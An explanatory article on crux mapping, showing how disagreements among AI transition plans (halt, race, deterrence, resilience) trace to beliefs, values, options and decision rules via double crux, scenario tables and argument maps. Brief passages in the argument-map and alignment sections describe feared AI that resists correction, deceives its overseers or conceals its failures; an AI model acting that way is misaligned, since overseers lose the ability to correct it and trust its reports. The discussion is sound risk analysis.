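# Crux mapping: tracing disagreements between AI transition plans to underlying beliefs

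## What is a crux, and when does it explain why two plans differ?

Crux mapping is a way of analysing disagreement. An analyst takes two or more opposed positions and looks for the few beliefs or values that account for the opposition. Each of these is a crux: a belief or value such that a person who changed it would also change the conclusion at issue. In AI policy, researchers use the method on transition plans, which are published proposals for what governments, companies or researchers should do as AI approaches and passes human ability. Many authors of such plans expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They nevertheless arrive at opposite prescriptions. (A prescription is what the author of a plan thinks should be done, as distinct from what the author predicts.)

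### Five families of plans

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large AI training runs and restrict research leading toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Others want their own country to stay ahead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" and proposes to win it by cutting regulation, building data centres and power supply, and exporting American AI to allies.

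In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan for deterrence and nonproliferation. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and they compare this threat to the way nuclear powers deter one another. They want governments to keep the threat stable and to deny terrorists AI chips and dangerous models.

Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models and says its aim is safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory third-party testing of such models, government power to block their release, and a coalition of democracies that withholds advanced chips from adversaries. He would keep stricter measures in reserve in case the dangers grow.

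The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarizes their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes resilience as the ability of institutions to adapt to harms that nobody could foresee.

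Both sides list alternatives to their own plan and reject them. Scher and colleagues reject licensing, defensive technology, a joint global project and racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a hands-off policy, a moratorium and a national monopoly. If each side knows what the others propose, the difference must come from an earlier step in their reasoning.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a conversational technique for finding the beliefs a disagreement depends on. Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) gave the first full public account of it. Its running example is a disagreement over statement A, "middle school students should wear uniforms". Suppose a supporter believes B, that uniforms soften class distinctions because pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. B is a crux for her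 if learning that B is false would make her give up A. It is a crux for her opponent if learning that B is true would make him accept A. When both conditions hold and the two people disagree about B, they have a double crux.

The procedure in the handbook of CFAR runs as follows:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, for instance 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, choose a specific test case, and talk about actions where possible. "Should AI slow down?" might become "Should governments prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations?", which is the limit that Scher and colleagues suggest.
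3. Look for double cruxes. Each person first lists their own cruxes alone, then the two compare lists and say what evidence would make them stop believing each item.
4. Check the result. Each person imagines losing the argument about B and asks whether they really would change their mind about A.
5. Repeat, with B now in the place of A, until the pair reach a question that they can research or test.

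In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the same handbook, Sabien counts the conversation a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled their original disagreement. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. He also concedes that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

Applying this idea to policy raises two complications. First, the conditionals "if B then A" and "if not B then not A" make better sense as claims about a particular person, given everything else that person believes and wants, than as pure logic. Read as pure logic, they make A and B equivalent, and it is hard to see how a statement could explain its own equivalent. A parent who likes uniforms because they are cheap can lose the argument about class distinctions and still like uniforms, so B can be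 a crux for one supporter of the policy but not for another. Second, a person may have no single crux. CFAR allows for someone who has eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough. No one belief is decisive for that person, and an analyst looking for "the" crux will either find none or choose one arbitrarily.

### Adversarial collaboration

In experimental science the nearest equivalent is adversarial collaboration, joint research by people who disagree and who settle in advance what evidence would move each side. It addresses a problem described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025), in which scholars keep producing results "in separate worlds" and never resolve their differences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out a protocol that advises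 opponents to name the results that would change their minds, to have a trusted arbiter record those predictions, and to accept beforehand that the initial study will be inconclusive. They presented the method as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later they acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988.

Their own dispute shows what can happen when a crux is tested. People who read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a passion for social justice, tend to judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because anyone who is both is a bank teller. Kahneman thought that readers were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought that some of them misread "and" as including people who fit only one of the descriptions, as it can in "we invited friends and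 colleagues". They agreed to try the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected the error to disappear, and Kahneman expected it to stay.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. When participants also judged one unrelated occupation, their average estimates were 24.6 bank tellers and 40.2 feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Without the unrelated item, the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, as Hertwig had predicted. With five unrelated items, the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. The answer to the question they had agreed on depended on a design detail that neither man had included in his prediction, and they still disagreed when the project ended.

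Kahneman came to expect this. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, in which each would accept in advance that a certain result would contradict their theory, then find a reason why it did not within minutes of seeing it. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". It is a reason for caution about step 4 of the double crux procedure, because people can be wrong about what would change their minds even when they answer sincerely.

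### Four inputs to a prescription

A prescription depends on beliefs, values (how good or bad each outcome would be), the options that are actually available, and a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and a crux can lie in any of the four. Sabien's handbook chapter assumes that two moral, intelligent people would agree if they held the same underlying beliefs. That assumption does not carry over to policy, because they could still differ on the other three inputs.

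A crux can be a factual belief, such as whether society can absorb attacks that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on the claim that it can. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in the same series, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure, where operators can leave known software flaws unfixed for years. Someone who changed their mind about whether society can absorb these attacks would have good reason to change their mind about whether to restrict dangerous models.

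People who agree on every probability can still favor different plans because their values differ. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by an adversary was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race will reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Such an official could accept every forecast made by advocates of a halt and still oppose one.

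The disagreement over a halt is largely about which options exist. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Scher and colleagues, writing some months later, devote much of their proposal to verification: finding existing chips, inspecting data centres, and if necessary disrupting the projects of states that defy the agreement. They also grant that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), Anthropic's founders held that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories reached the frontier. On that view nobody can choose a halt, and the remaining question is who builds it. Whether an option exists is partly a matter of belief, but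 it deserves separate treatment because people can create options. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement is missing, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger.

The decision rule is the easiest input to overlook. Scher and colleagues write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", without first weighing that chance against the benefits of going ahead. This is a threshold rule, which sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk. A person who weighs expected harms against expected benefits has no such limit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a much stricter threshold from 1945, when scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

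### When delay beats proceeding

A small calculation makes the interplay of these inputs visible. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds without delay, and q the chance if governments delay it. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and D the cost of delay, in the same units. D covers such things as the benefits forgone and the lead given up, both of which Scher and colleagues count among the drawbacks of their own plan. For a person who minimises expected loss, proceeding costs p × L, while delaying costs q × L + D. Delay is therefore the better choice when

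(p − q) × L > D.

When L is 100 and D is 2, delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points.

| Chance without delay (p) | Chance with delay (q) | (p − q) × L | Better choice when D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 | Delay |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | Proceed |
| 20% | 19% | 1 | Proceed |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 | Delay |

The people in the top two rows have the same values, options and decision rule, and they agree that delay would halve the risk. They recommend different plans because one estimates the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, so delay would reduce it by 10 percentage points on the first estimate and only half a point on the second. Their beliefs about risk are the crux, because swapping their estimates would also swap their recommendations.

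The person in the third row is as frightened as the person in the first but still proceeds. She may think that some parties would evade a treaty, or that researchers would make little use of the extra time. The person in the last row thinks catastrophe unlikely but delays anyway, because he expects delay to remove most of the danger. The decision depends on the difference between p and q, so a plan's critics can dispute either value. A change in L or D can also reverse the decision.

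A change of rule can also change which plan a person favors. Under Compton's limit, the person who puts the risk at 1% may not proceed, because that is more than three thousand times the limit. A delay that leaves the risk at 0.5% also breaks the limit, so she would favor a longer delay than the one on offer. Scher and colleagues want something like this, a halt that lasts until the problem is solved.

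### Explaining estimates and explaining prescriptions

Explaining why two people give different probabilities of catastrophe therefore doesn't, by itself, explain why they back different plans. Suppose that L and D are as above and that everyone thinks delay would halve the risk. Someone who puts p at 40% and someone who puts it at 20% both want delay, despite the large gap between their estimates. Someone at 5% and someone at 3% disagree about delay, although their estimates are nearly the same. The first expects delay to reduce the risk by 2.5 points, which is enough to justify it, while the second expects a reduction of only 1.5 points, which is not.

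The distinction affects what we can learn from research such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, whose 22 participants disagreed about the size of the risk. To draw conclusions about plans from these estimates, an analyst must also show that the gap between them is large enough, and in the right range, to change what people would do. The gap may not change their plans. Scher and colleagues point out, for example, that someone with no fear of misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the risk of war.

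### Justifying a plan and causing its adoption

A belief justifies a plan if the argument for the plan depends on it, and causes the plan's adoption if the author would have chosen differently without that belief. Readers of a published plan see the justification and can easily assume it was also the cause.

Kahneman thought that in politics and religion the conclusion usually comes first: "People believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion." He cites experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross in which participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. Those told they had done well rated themselves as more empathetic, and they kept this higher opinion of themselves after the experimenters said the feedback had been a mix-up. Kahneman noticed the same thing in himself. After he publicly retracted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* because the studies behind it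 had failed to replicate, he could not name one important opinion that had changed as a result. Sabien also allows for this, writing that a person who loses the argument about dress codes may discover "other unstated reasons" for wanting them.

Two of the plans show how hard it is to answer this question from a text. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders write that they started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. This is a claim about what caused their own actions, and Kahneman's evidence gives some reason to be wary of such claims, even sincere ones. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* recounts that three senior officials drew up the American Action Plan over 180 days, under an executive order entitled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The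 goal of leadership was therefore set before they began to write. Their arguments for it may be good, and may well have moved the President earlier, but they can hardly be what led the three officials to choose that goal.

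## How do scenario matrices and strategy tables connect beliefs to plans?

A published plan usually recommends one strategy for one expected future, so readers can't tell what its author would have advised if the future looked different. An analyst can lay out the alternatives in a scenario matrix, a grid that crosses the possible answers to a few uncertain questions so that each cell represents one possible world. Adding a recommended strategy to each cell turns the matrix into a conditional strategy table. Readers can then look for cruxes by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the recommended strategy changes.

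### Eight worlds from three questions

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) built such a table for the United States in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government.

Sullivan and Feldman began by choosing three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time at impressive but uneven abilities? Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, for instance by stealing a model or by distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one)? And is China racing to build the most advanced models, or does it plan to imitate them and focus on putting AI to use? Two answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. They then described each world and proposed a strategy for it.

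| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider emergency mobilisation; impose the strictest export controls; explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead, pace development for safety, share selectively with allies |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks |
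| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences or block others |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Long-term industrial policy and fast adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps as open models |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

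The last step is to compare worlds that differ in a single answer. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", a secretive mobilisation of public money and industry. Worlds Two, Three and Five each differ from World One in one answer. In World Two, China isn't racing, and they think the mobilisation would probably be unnecessary. In World Three, a single national project would add little security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. In World Five, superintelligence is out of reach, so research spending need not rise to emergency levels. All three questions are therefore cruxes for someone who favours mobilisation because they believe the United States is in World One.

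Different policies can have different cruxes. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as possible in World One, but they warn that in World Seven controls could undermine America's efforts to spread its AI systems. In World Three, the value of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed its own alternative to American chips, the controls are almost useless, but if Chinese firms are catching up through theft or distillation, the controls still give the United States more time. The reason copying is easy isn't one of the three axes, so two people could agree on which world they live in and still disagree about chip controls.

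An analyst also has to decide how large a change in strategy counts. Sullivan and Feldman's advice differs at least slightly in each of the eight worlds, so if every difference counts, every question is a crux in every world. The comparison becomes informative only after the analyst names a particular decision, such as whether to mobilise.

### Tables built on other questions

In a 2025 report, RAND, an American policy research institute, sorted eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks) by how centralised AGI development is and by the geopolitical outcome. A summary reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development leaves the United States ahead of everyone else. In "The Corked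 Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

This arrangement is less useful for finding cruxes because one of its two dimensions is a result. A reader can see how centralisation might affect the balance of power, but must still work out what a government should do about it. "The Corked Bottle" also treats a halt as something that happens to the world, whereas Scher and colleagues treat it as a choice.

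In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four courses governments might take: building an "off switch" that leads to an international halt, a US national project to dominate AI, light-touch regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause extinction. They rated each course low, mid or high on four risks. The halt scored low for loss of control, misuse and war, and mid for "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. The national project scored high on every risk except misuse.

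No other course beats the halt on any of the four risks, so anyone who accepts the ratings will find the halt at least as good as its rivals however they weigh those risks, even if they ignore loss of control altogether. A critic must therefore either dispute the ratings, which are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, or appeal to considerations outside them. Barnett and Scher themselves acknowledge that a halt is hard to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. They also warn that they may have misrepresented other people's plans, because published accounts are often vague.

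In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a different plan for each of four levels of political will. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work, while the US government's backing might allow one to three years. A leading company acting alone could use a lead of two to nine months. With almost no institutional support, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power. Greenblatt's view of the danger is the same across all four plans, so two people who recommend different plans may agree completely about AI and disagree only about what politicians and executives will be willing to do.

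Anthropic's 2023 *Core views on AI safety* ties the company's plans to a single technical question, how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, safety takes a large scientific and engineering effort, and Anthropic would help by finding safe training methods and spreading them. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic would collect evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world could avoid building dangerous systems. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how researchers might notice that they are in the pessimistic scenario. They would train a model, check it for misalignment, rewind the training and try again. If the attempts kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and explain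 why the problem looked intractable.

### When would the authors of Plan A choose another plan?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group sketched four alternatives. Plan D is an unrestrained race. In Plan C, the leading American developers give up a few months of their lead to work on safety, and Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, possibly including sabotage. Plan S shuts AI development down. In the sketches of B, C and D, negotiations fail because the US government will not let China verify American compliance, so a diplomatic decision separates those three plans from Plan A.

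In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, said he currently thinks Plan A is more feasible and more stable than a shutdown (Plan S). If Plan S turned out to be better on both counts, he said, "Maybe I would switch to advocating something like Plan S." He also thought that people who are very afraid of regulators making technical mistakes should prefer Plan S. In a written reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project went a little further, saying that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

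None of these conditions comes with a threshold, but the reasoning behind the ten-year timetable is more specific. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that the slowdown can't last indefinitely because treaties collapse, and notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran "barely made it two years". China could also hide chips. The project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of the existing stock, and that a secret programme using the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As hardware and algorithms improve, it also gets easier to train a dangerous model on a few scattered machines. The same reasoning would favour moving faster if the hidden programme needed only three years, while one of the arguments against a longer pause would be much weaker if treaties tended to last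 for fifty. Alexander reports that the group would change its recommended speed in either direction if the calculation changed.

Kokotajlo also rejected one supposed crux. His interviewer suggested that Plan A would look worse to someone who thought it would be easy to align AI systems (make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), because the plan gives two governments a lot of power. "That seems totally false to me," Kokotajlo answered. He thinks the plan's transparency rules and ban on sudden leaps in capability would prevent AI-enabled dictatorship better than anything else on his list except perhaps a shutdown.

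### Alignment and agreement

Two questions recur in these tables: how hard alignment is, and whether governments can make an international agreement work. They can be crossed using the calculation from the previous section, in which catastrophe costs 100 and delay costs 2. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without delay is 2% if alignment is tractable and 20% if it is hard. Suppose also that an agreement to delay removes half of this risk if it is feasible, but only a twentieth if it is not, because the parties cheat. The gain from delay is then

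p × r × L,

with p and L as before, and r for the share of the risk that the agreement removes. Delay is worthwhile when the gain exceeds 2.

| Alignment | Agreement | Gain from delay | Better choice | Published plans that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Infeasible | 0.1 | Proceed | White House |
| Tractable | Feasible | 1 | Proceed | None clearly |
| Hard | Infeasible | 1 | Proceed | Hendrycks and colleagues; Plans B and C of the AI Futures Project; Greenblatt's plans for weak political will |
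| Hard | Feasible | 10 | Delay | Scher and colleagues; Barnett and Scher; Plans A and S of the AI Futures Project |

Some of these placements are loose. The White House started from a goal rather than a view of alignment, and Amodei, who keeps stricter measures in reserve, belongs somewhere between the first and third rows. Kokotajlo would object to the second row because the numbers include only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI and leave out the danger of concentrated power, which an agreement could also reduce.

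Changing only one answer in the first row leaves the advice at "Proceed". If alignment is hard but no agreement would hold, delay achieves too little. If an agreement would hold but alignment is tractable, there is too little risk to remove. Changing both answers reverses the advice, because the two quantities multiply.

This causes a problem for the double crux procedure. Suppose a person in the first row talks with a person in the fourth. The second person would give up on delay if she changed her mind about either alignment or treaties, so both beliefs are cruxes for her. The first person would still proceed if he were wrong about alignment alone or treaties alone, so neither belief is a crux for him on its own. The pair therefore have no double crux, although their disagreement consists of exactly those two beliefs. A questioner should ask him about both beliefs together, because asking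 about them one at a time might suggest that no evidence could change his mind.

Sullivan and Feldman's worlds contain the same pattern. A person in World Six, where superintelligence is out of reach and China isn't racing, sees no case for emergency mobilisation. If only superintelligence comes within reach, the United States is in World Two, and if only China starts racing, it is in World Five. Neither change alone makes the case for mobilisation, but both together put the United States in World One, where there is one. For this decision, a person in World One has three cruxes, a person in World Two, Three or Five has one, and a person in any of the other four worlds has none.

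### What a grid leaves out

Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells in a matrix, so three questions give 8 cells and ten give 1,024, too many to describe and compare by hand. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions that bear on the choice between their four courses. Analysts have to pick a few, and a question they leave out cannot show up as a crux.

Alignment difficulty is the most important omission. Sullivan and Feldman consider loss of control within several of their worlds, but they suggest adding a separate axis for beneficial and dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence is clearly within reach. The think tank CFG arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is, and describes their placement as approximate. Scher and colleagues' case for a halt rests largely on a belief about alignment difficulty, and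 neither arrangement would lead a reader to it. The four-row table above instead assumes that dangerous AI will arrive within the planning period, so it has no place for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

A question can also matter greatly for strategy without explaining any disagreement, if everyone answers it the same way. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Brandt and Segal asked several hundred people, mostly foreign policy experts, to place the world of 2035 on two scales. More than 80% expected global AI governance to have little coherence. On the second scale, 46% expected a few actors to control the most advanced AI and 54% expected the capability to spread to dozens, with only 10% near the middle. The spread of capability is therefore the better candidate for a crux among these respondents. But Brandt and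 Segal did not report which strategy each group preferred, so the survey data can't show whether this split leads to different plans. The sample also leans heavily towards North Americans and older people.

The answers are rarely independent. If each of Sullivan and Feldman's questions were a separate coin toss, World One would have a probability of 12.5%. But they expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence. If China raced whenever superintelligence was within reach, World Two would disappear and the probability of World One would double to 25%. Policy also affects the answers, since export controls make catching up harder.

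Difficulty and agreement are linked too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) finds that game-theoretic models of the race to AGI begin to allow cooperation once they include shared existential risks. More than 70% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Visible danger may therefore make a treaty feasible, which would push the world from the third row of the table towards the fourth. But Kokotajlo's main fear is that a capable misaligned system might conceal its failures until it was too late to respond, in which case alignment would be hard without frightening anyone into an agreement. Progress in AI could also help a treaty last. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that AI systems could eventually enforce such a deal, though their ability to do so will be weak when the deal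 has to start.

Some cells fit several strategies. In World Four, Sullivan and Feldman would consider holding back, using a short lead to block other countries, or using it to strengthen defences. The fourth row of the table above contains both a ten-year slowdown and a shutdown. Their proponents agree on the two answers that define the row but disagree about how long treaties last, how much a hidden project could achieve, and how much benefit to give up.

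Scenario matrices and strategy tables usually use one fixed set of values. Sullivan and Feldman define success partly as keeping American advantages over China, so an official in Beijing could accept their description of every scenario and still write different advice in every cell.

### Planning for several cells at once

Defenders of these tools usually say they are meant for planning and should not be judged as explanations of disagreement. Sullivan and Feldman write that their purpose is "to discipline strategy in the face of uncertainty". They want the government to have a plan ready for each world and intelligence agencies to watch for signs of a shift from one world to another. Kokotajlo defends detailed scenarios similarly in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, saying that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how governments would carry them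 out.

This is a fair defence of the tables, and it limits what anyone can conclude from them, because a matrix can prepare a government well even if no real dispute divides along its axes. Sullivan and Feldman also claim that placing each side of an argument on the matrix often shows whether the two disagree about policy or about the future they expect, but they don't demonstrate this with an actual dispute.

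For planning, their method starts with a base case, the world that policymakers think most likely. Policymakers test each proposal against it, then hedge against the worst of the other worlds. The four-row table shows why the hedge matters. Suppose a person gives the fourth row a probability of 15% and divides the rest equally among the other three. The fourth row is then the least likely, and the other three all favour proceeding, but the expected gain from delay is still about 2.1, slightly more than the loss of 2 it causes.

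Robust decision-making goes further and does without a base case. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems such as water supply, where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts simulate a candidate strategy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. They then revise the strategy to cope with those conditions and compare the revised versions. They want a strategy with tolerable results across many futures, even if it is the best choice in few of them. A common measure is regret, the difference between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result any available strategy could have achieved there.

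In the four-row table, delay has a regret of 1.9 in the first row, 1 in the second and third, and 0 in the fourth. Proceeding has no regret in the first three rows and 8 in the fourth. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose delay, although it is the best choice in only one row. This calculation needs no probabilities for the rows, but it still depends on how people value the outcomes. If the loss from delay were 6 instead of 2, delay's largest regret would be 5.9 and proceeding's would be 4, so the planner would proceed.

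RAND has applied part of this approach to AI. It modeled competing blocs under varied assumptions about technology, deployment and capital, to see under what conditions the blocs converge or the gap between them becomes irreversible. This maps possible futures, but a full robust analysis would also test rival strategies against them.

Several plans already include measures that are robust across scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman expect computing power, talent, energy and basic research to be useful in most of their worlds. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the capacity to halt AI before deciding whether to do so, and they argue that the monitoring this requires would help against terrorism even if alignment proved easy. Plan A would place new data centres where a rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power.

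Hedging is harder when different cells call for incompatible actions. For World Seven, Sullivan and Feldman suggest releasing safe versions of important AI systems openly, because secrecy would gain little. For World One, they want governments and companies to protect the parameters of advanced models from theft. A government can publish a secret model later, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Officials who are unsure which of the two worlds they are in therefore have a reason to begin with secrecy, even if they think World Seven somewhat more likely.

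## What do argument maps, drawn by hand or by machine, show about where opponents part ways?

An argument map can hold dozens of questions, while a scenario matrix has room for only a few, because the map shows which claims support or undermine others and doesn't need a cell for every combination of answers. Researchers first drew maps of the AI debate by hand. More recently, some have used language models to extract arguments from interviews and compare thousands of them.

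### Cottier and Shah's diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, maps the disputed questions behind different approaches to alignment research. Arrows lead from each question to the problems and approaches that a given answer favours. The arrows represent evidence of varying strength, not logical implication.

One chain of arrows begins with the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal. Someone who answers yes has reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction. It might get around any safeguard that isn't nearly perfect, and it might deceive its overseers, so they could fail to see a catastrophe coming. Someone with that fear has reason to favour research that aims for something close to mathematical proof that a system is aligned. Someone who answers no may expect advanced AI to consist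 of many separate services with limited tasks. Developers would then have more chance to notice and correct mistakes as they go, so near-proof would matter less. Cottier and Shah think the first question is probably a strong crux for the choice between these research approaches. They also allow for deferring judgement until researchers have a clearer idea of what an agent is.

The chain ends in a choice of research programme, not of public policy. A reader pointed out that the diagram leaves out non-technical questions, such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. According to the reader, Shah expected developers to fix safety problems properly, while many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected superficial patches. One of the two authors agreed that this looked like "a real crux". This disagreement also matters for transition plans, because people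 who trust developers to correct their own mistakes have less reason to want governments to stop them.

Another reader asked why a particular arrow was there. The author who replied was no longer certain, because he hadn't written down the reason in detail. He also declined to add a different arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow on a hand-drawn map may therefore mean that two claims are unrelated, or only that their connection seemed too weak to justify the clutter.

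### Adding probabilities

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out in 2021 to extend the diagram and turn it into a quantitative model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers analogies between AI and other kinds of intelligence, possible routes to highly capable machines, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research, and how humans might lose control. The team built the model in software that can attach a probability to each hypothesis and calculate how it affects the others.

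One part of the model concerns iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to build capable AI by repeatedly training a new system to imitate a team of weaker, aligned ones. In the model, the method succeeds only if three conditions hold: the research is ready before highly capable machines arrive, the resulting systems can compete with unaligned ones, and the best solutions to the training objective are systems that try to do what their overseers want. If a user treated these conditions as independent and gave each a 60% probability, the chance of success would be about 22%. A user who was more pessimistic about timing and lowered only the first probability to 20% would get about 7%. Two users who got different results could compare their inputs to see which one caused the difference.

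The team could build this machinery, but it had not yet collected the expert estimates meant for it. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, explains why. Experts' probabilities are comparable only if the experts are answering the same question, and many of the central terms were in dispute. One was "mesa-optimiser", roughly a trained system that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its trainers chose. The team therefore planned to start with pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. An expert sorts cards with terms on them into groups, adds cards for anything missing and explains the arrangement. The team had tried this only on its own members. It also acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any numbers attached to it.

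Some disagreements were hard to map. When the team tried to model the case for MIRI's theoretical research, people disagreed about what the debate was about. The team set out three interpretations, could not get a consensus on them, and used a simpler placeholder instead. The draft model was meant to support decisions about catastrophic risk, but it also had no way to represent humanity agreeing never to build highly capable machines, so it left out the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

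The report is based on an extensive literature review and consultation with experts, which would take a lot of work to repeat for each new debate. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, explores using language models for this kind of modelling.

### How language models map a debate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. They covered episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two they could not obtain. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude did the task independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision.

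The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted conclusions and supporting premises from the summaries. Filtering for relevance left 1,943 conclusions, which the models sorted by topic and labelled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. They also assigned every premise to one of five types.

| Type of premise | What it states | Example from the podcast | Share left unstated |
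|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Formal verification never reaches complete certainty | 9.1% |
| Forecast | What will be the case | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation produces wealth gaps | 32.3% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection requires being deeply understood | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | What is good or desirable | Real human interaction is preferable | 42.5% |

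People rarely spell out every step of an argument, and 76% of the conclusions depend on at least one unstated premise. The models supplied these premises on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent. For example, one guest argued that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like keeping an extremely complex program free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs for that long.

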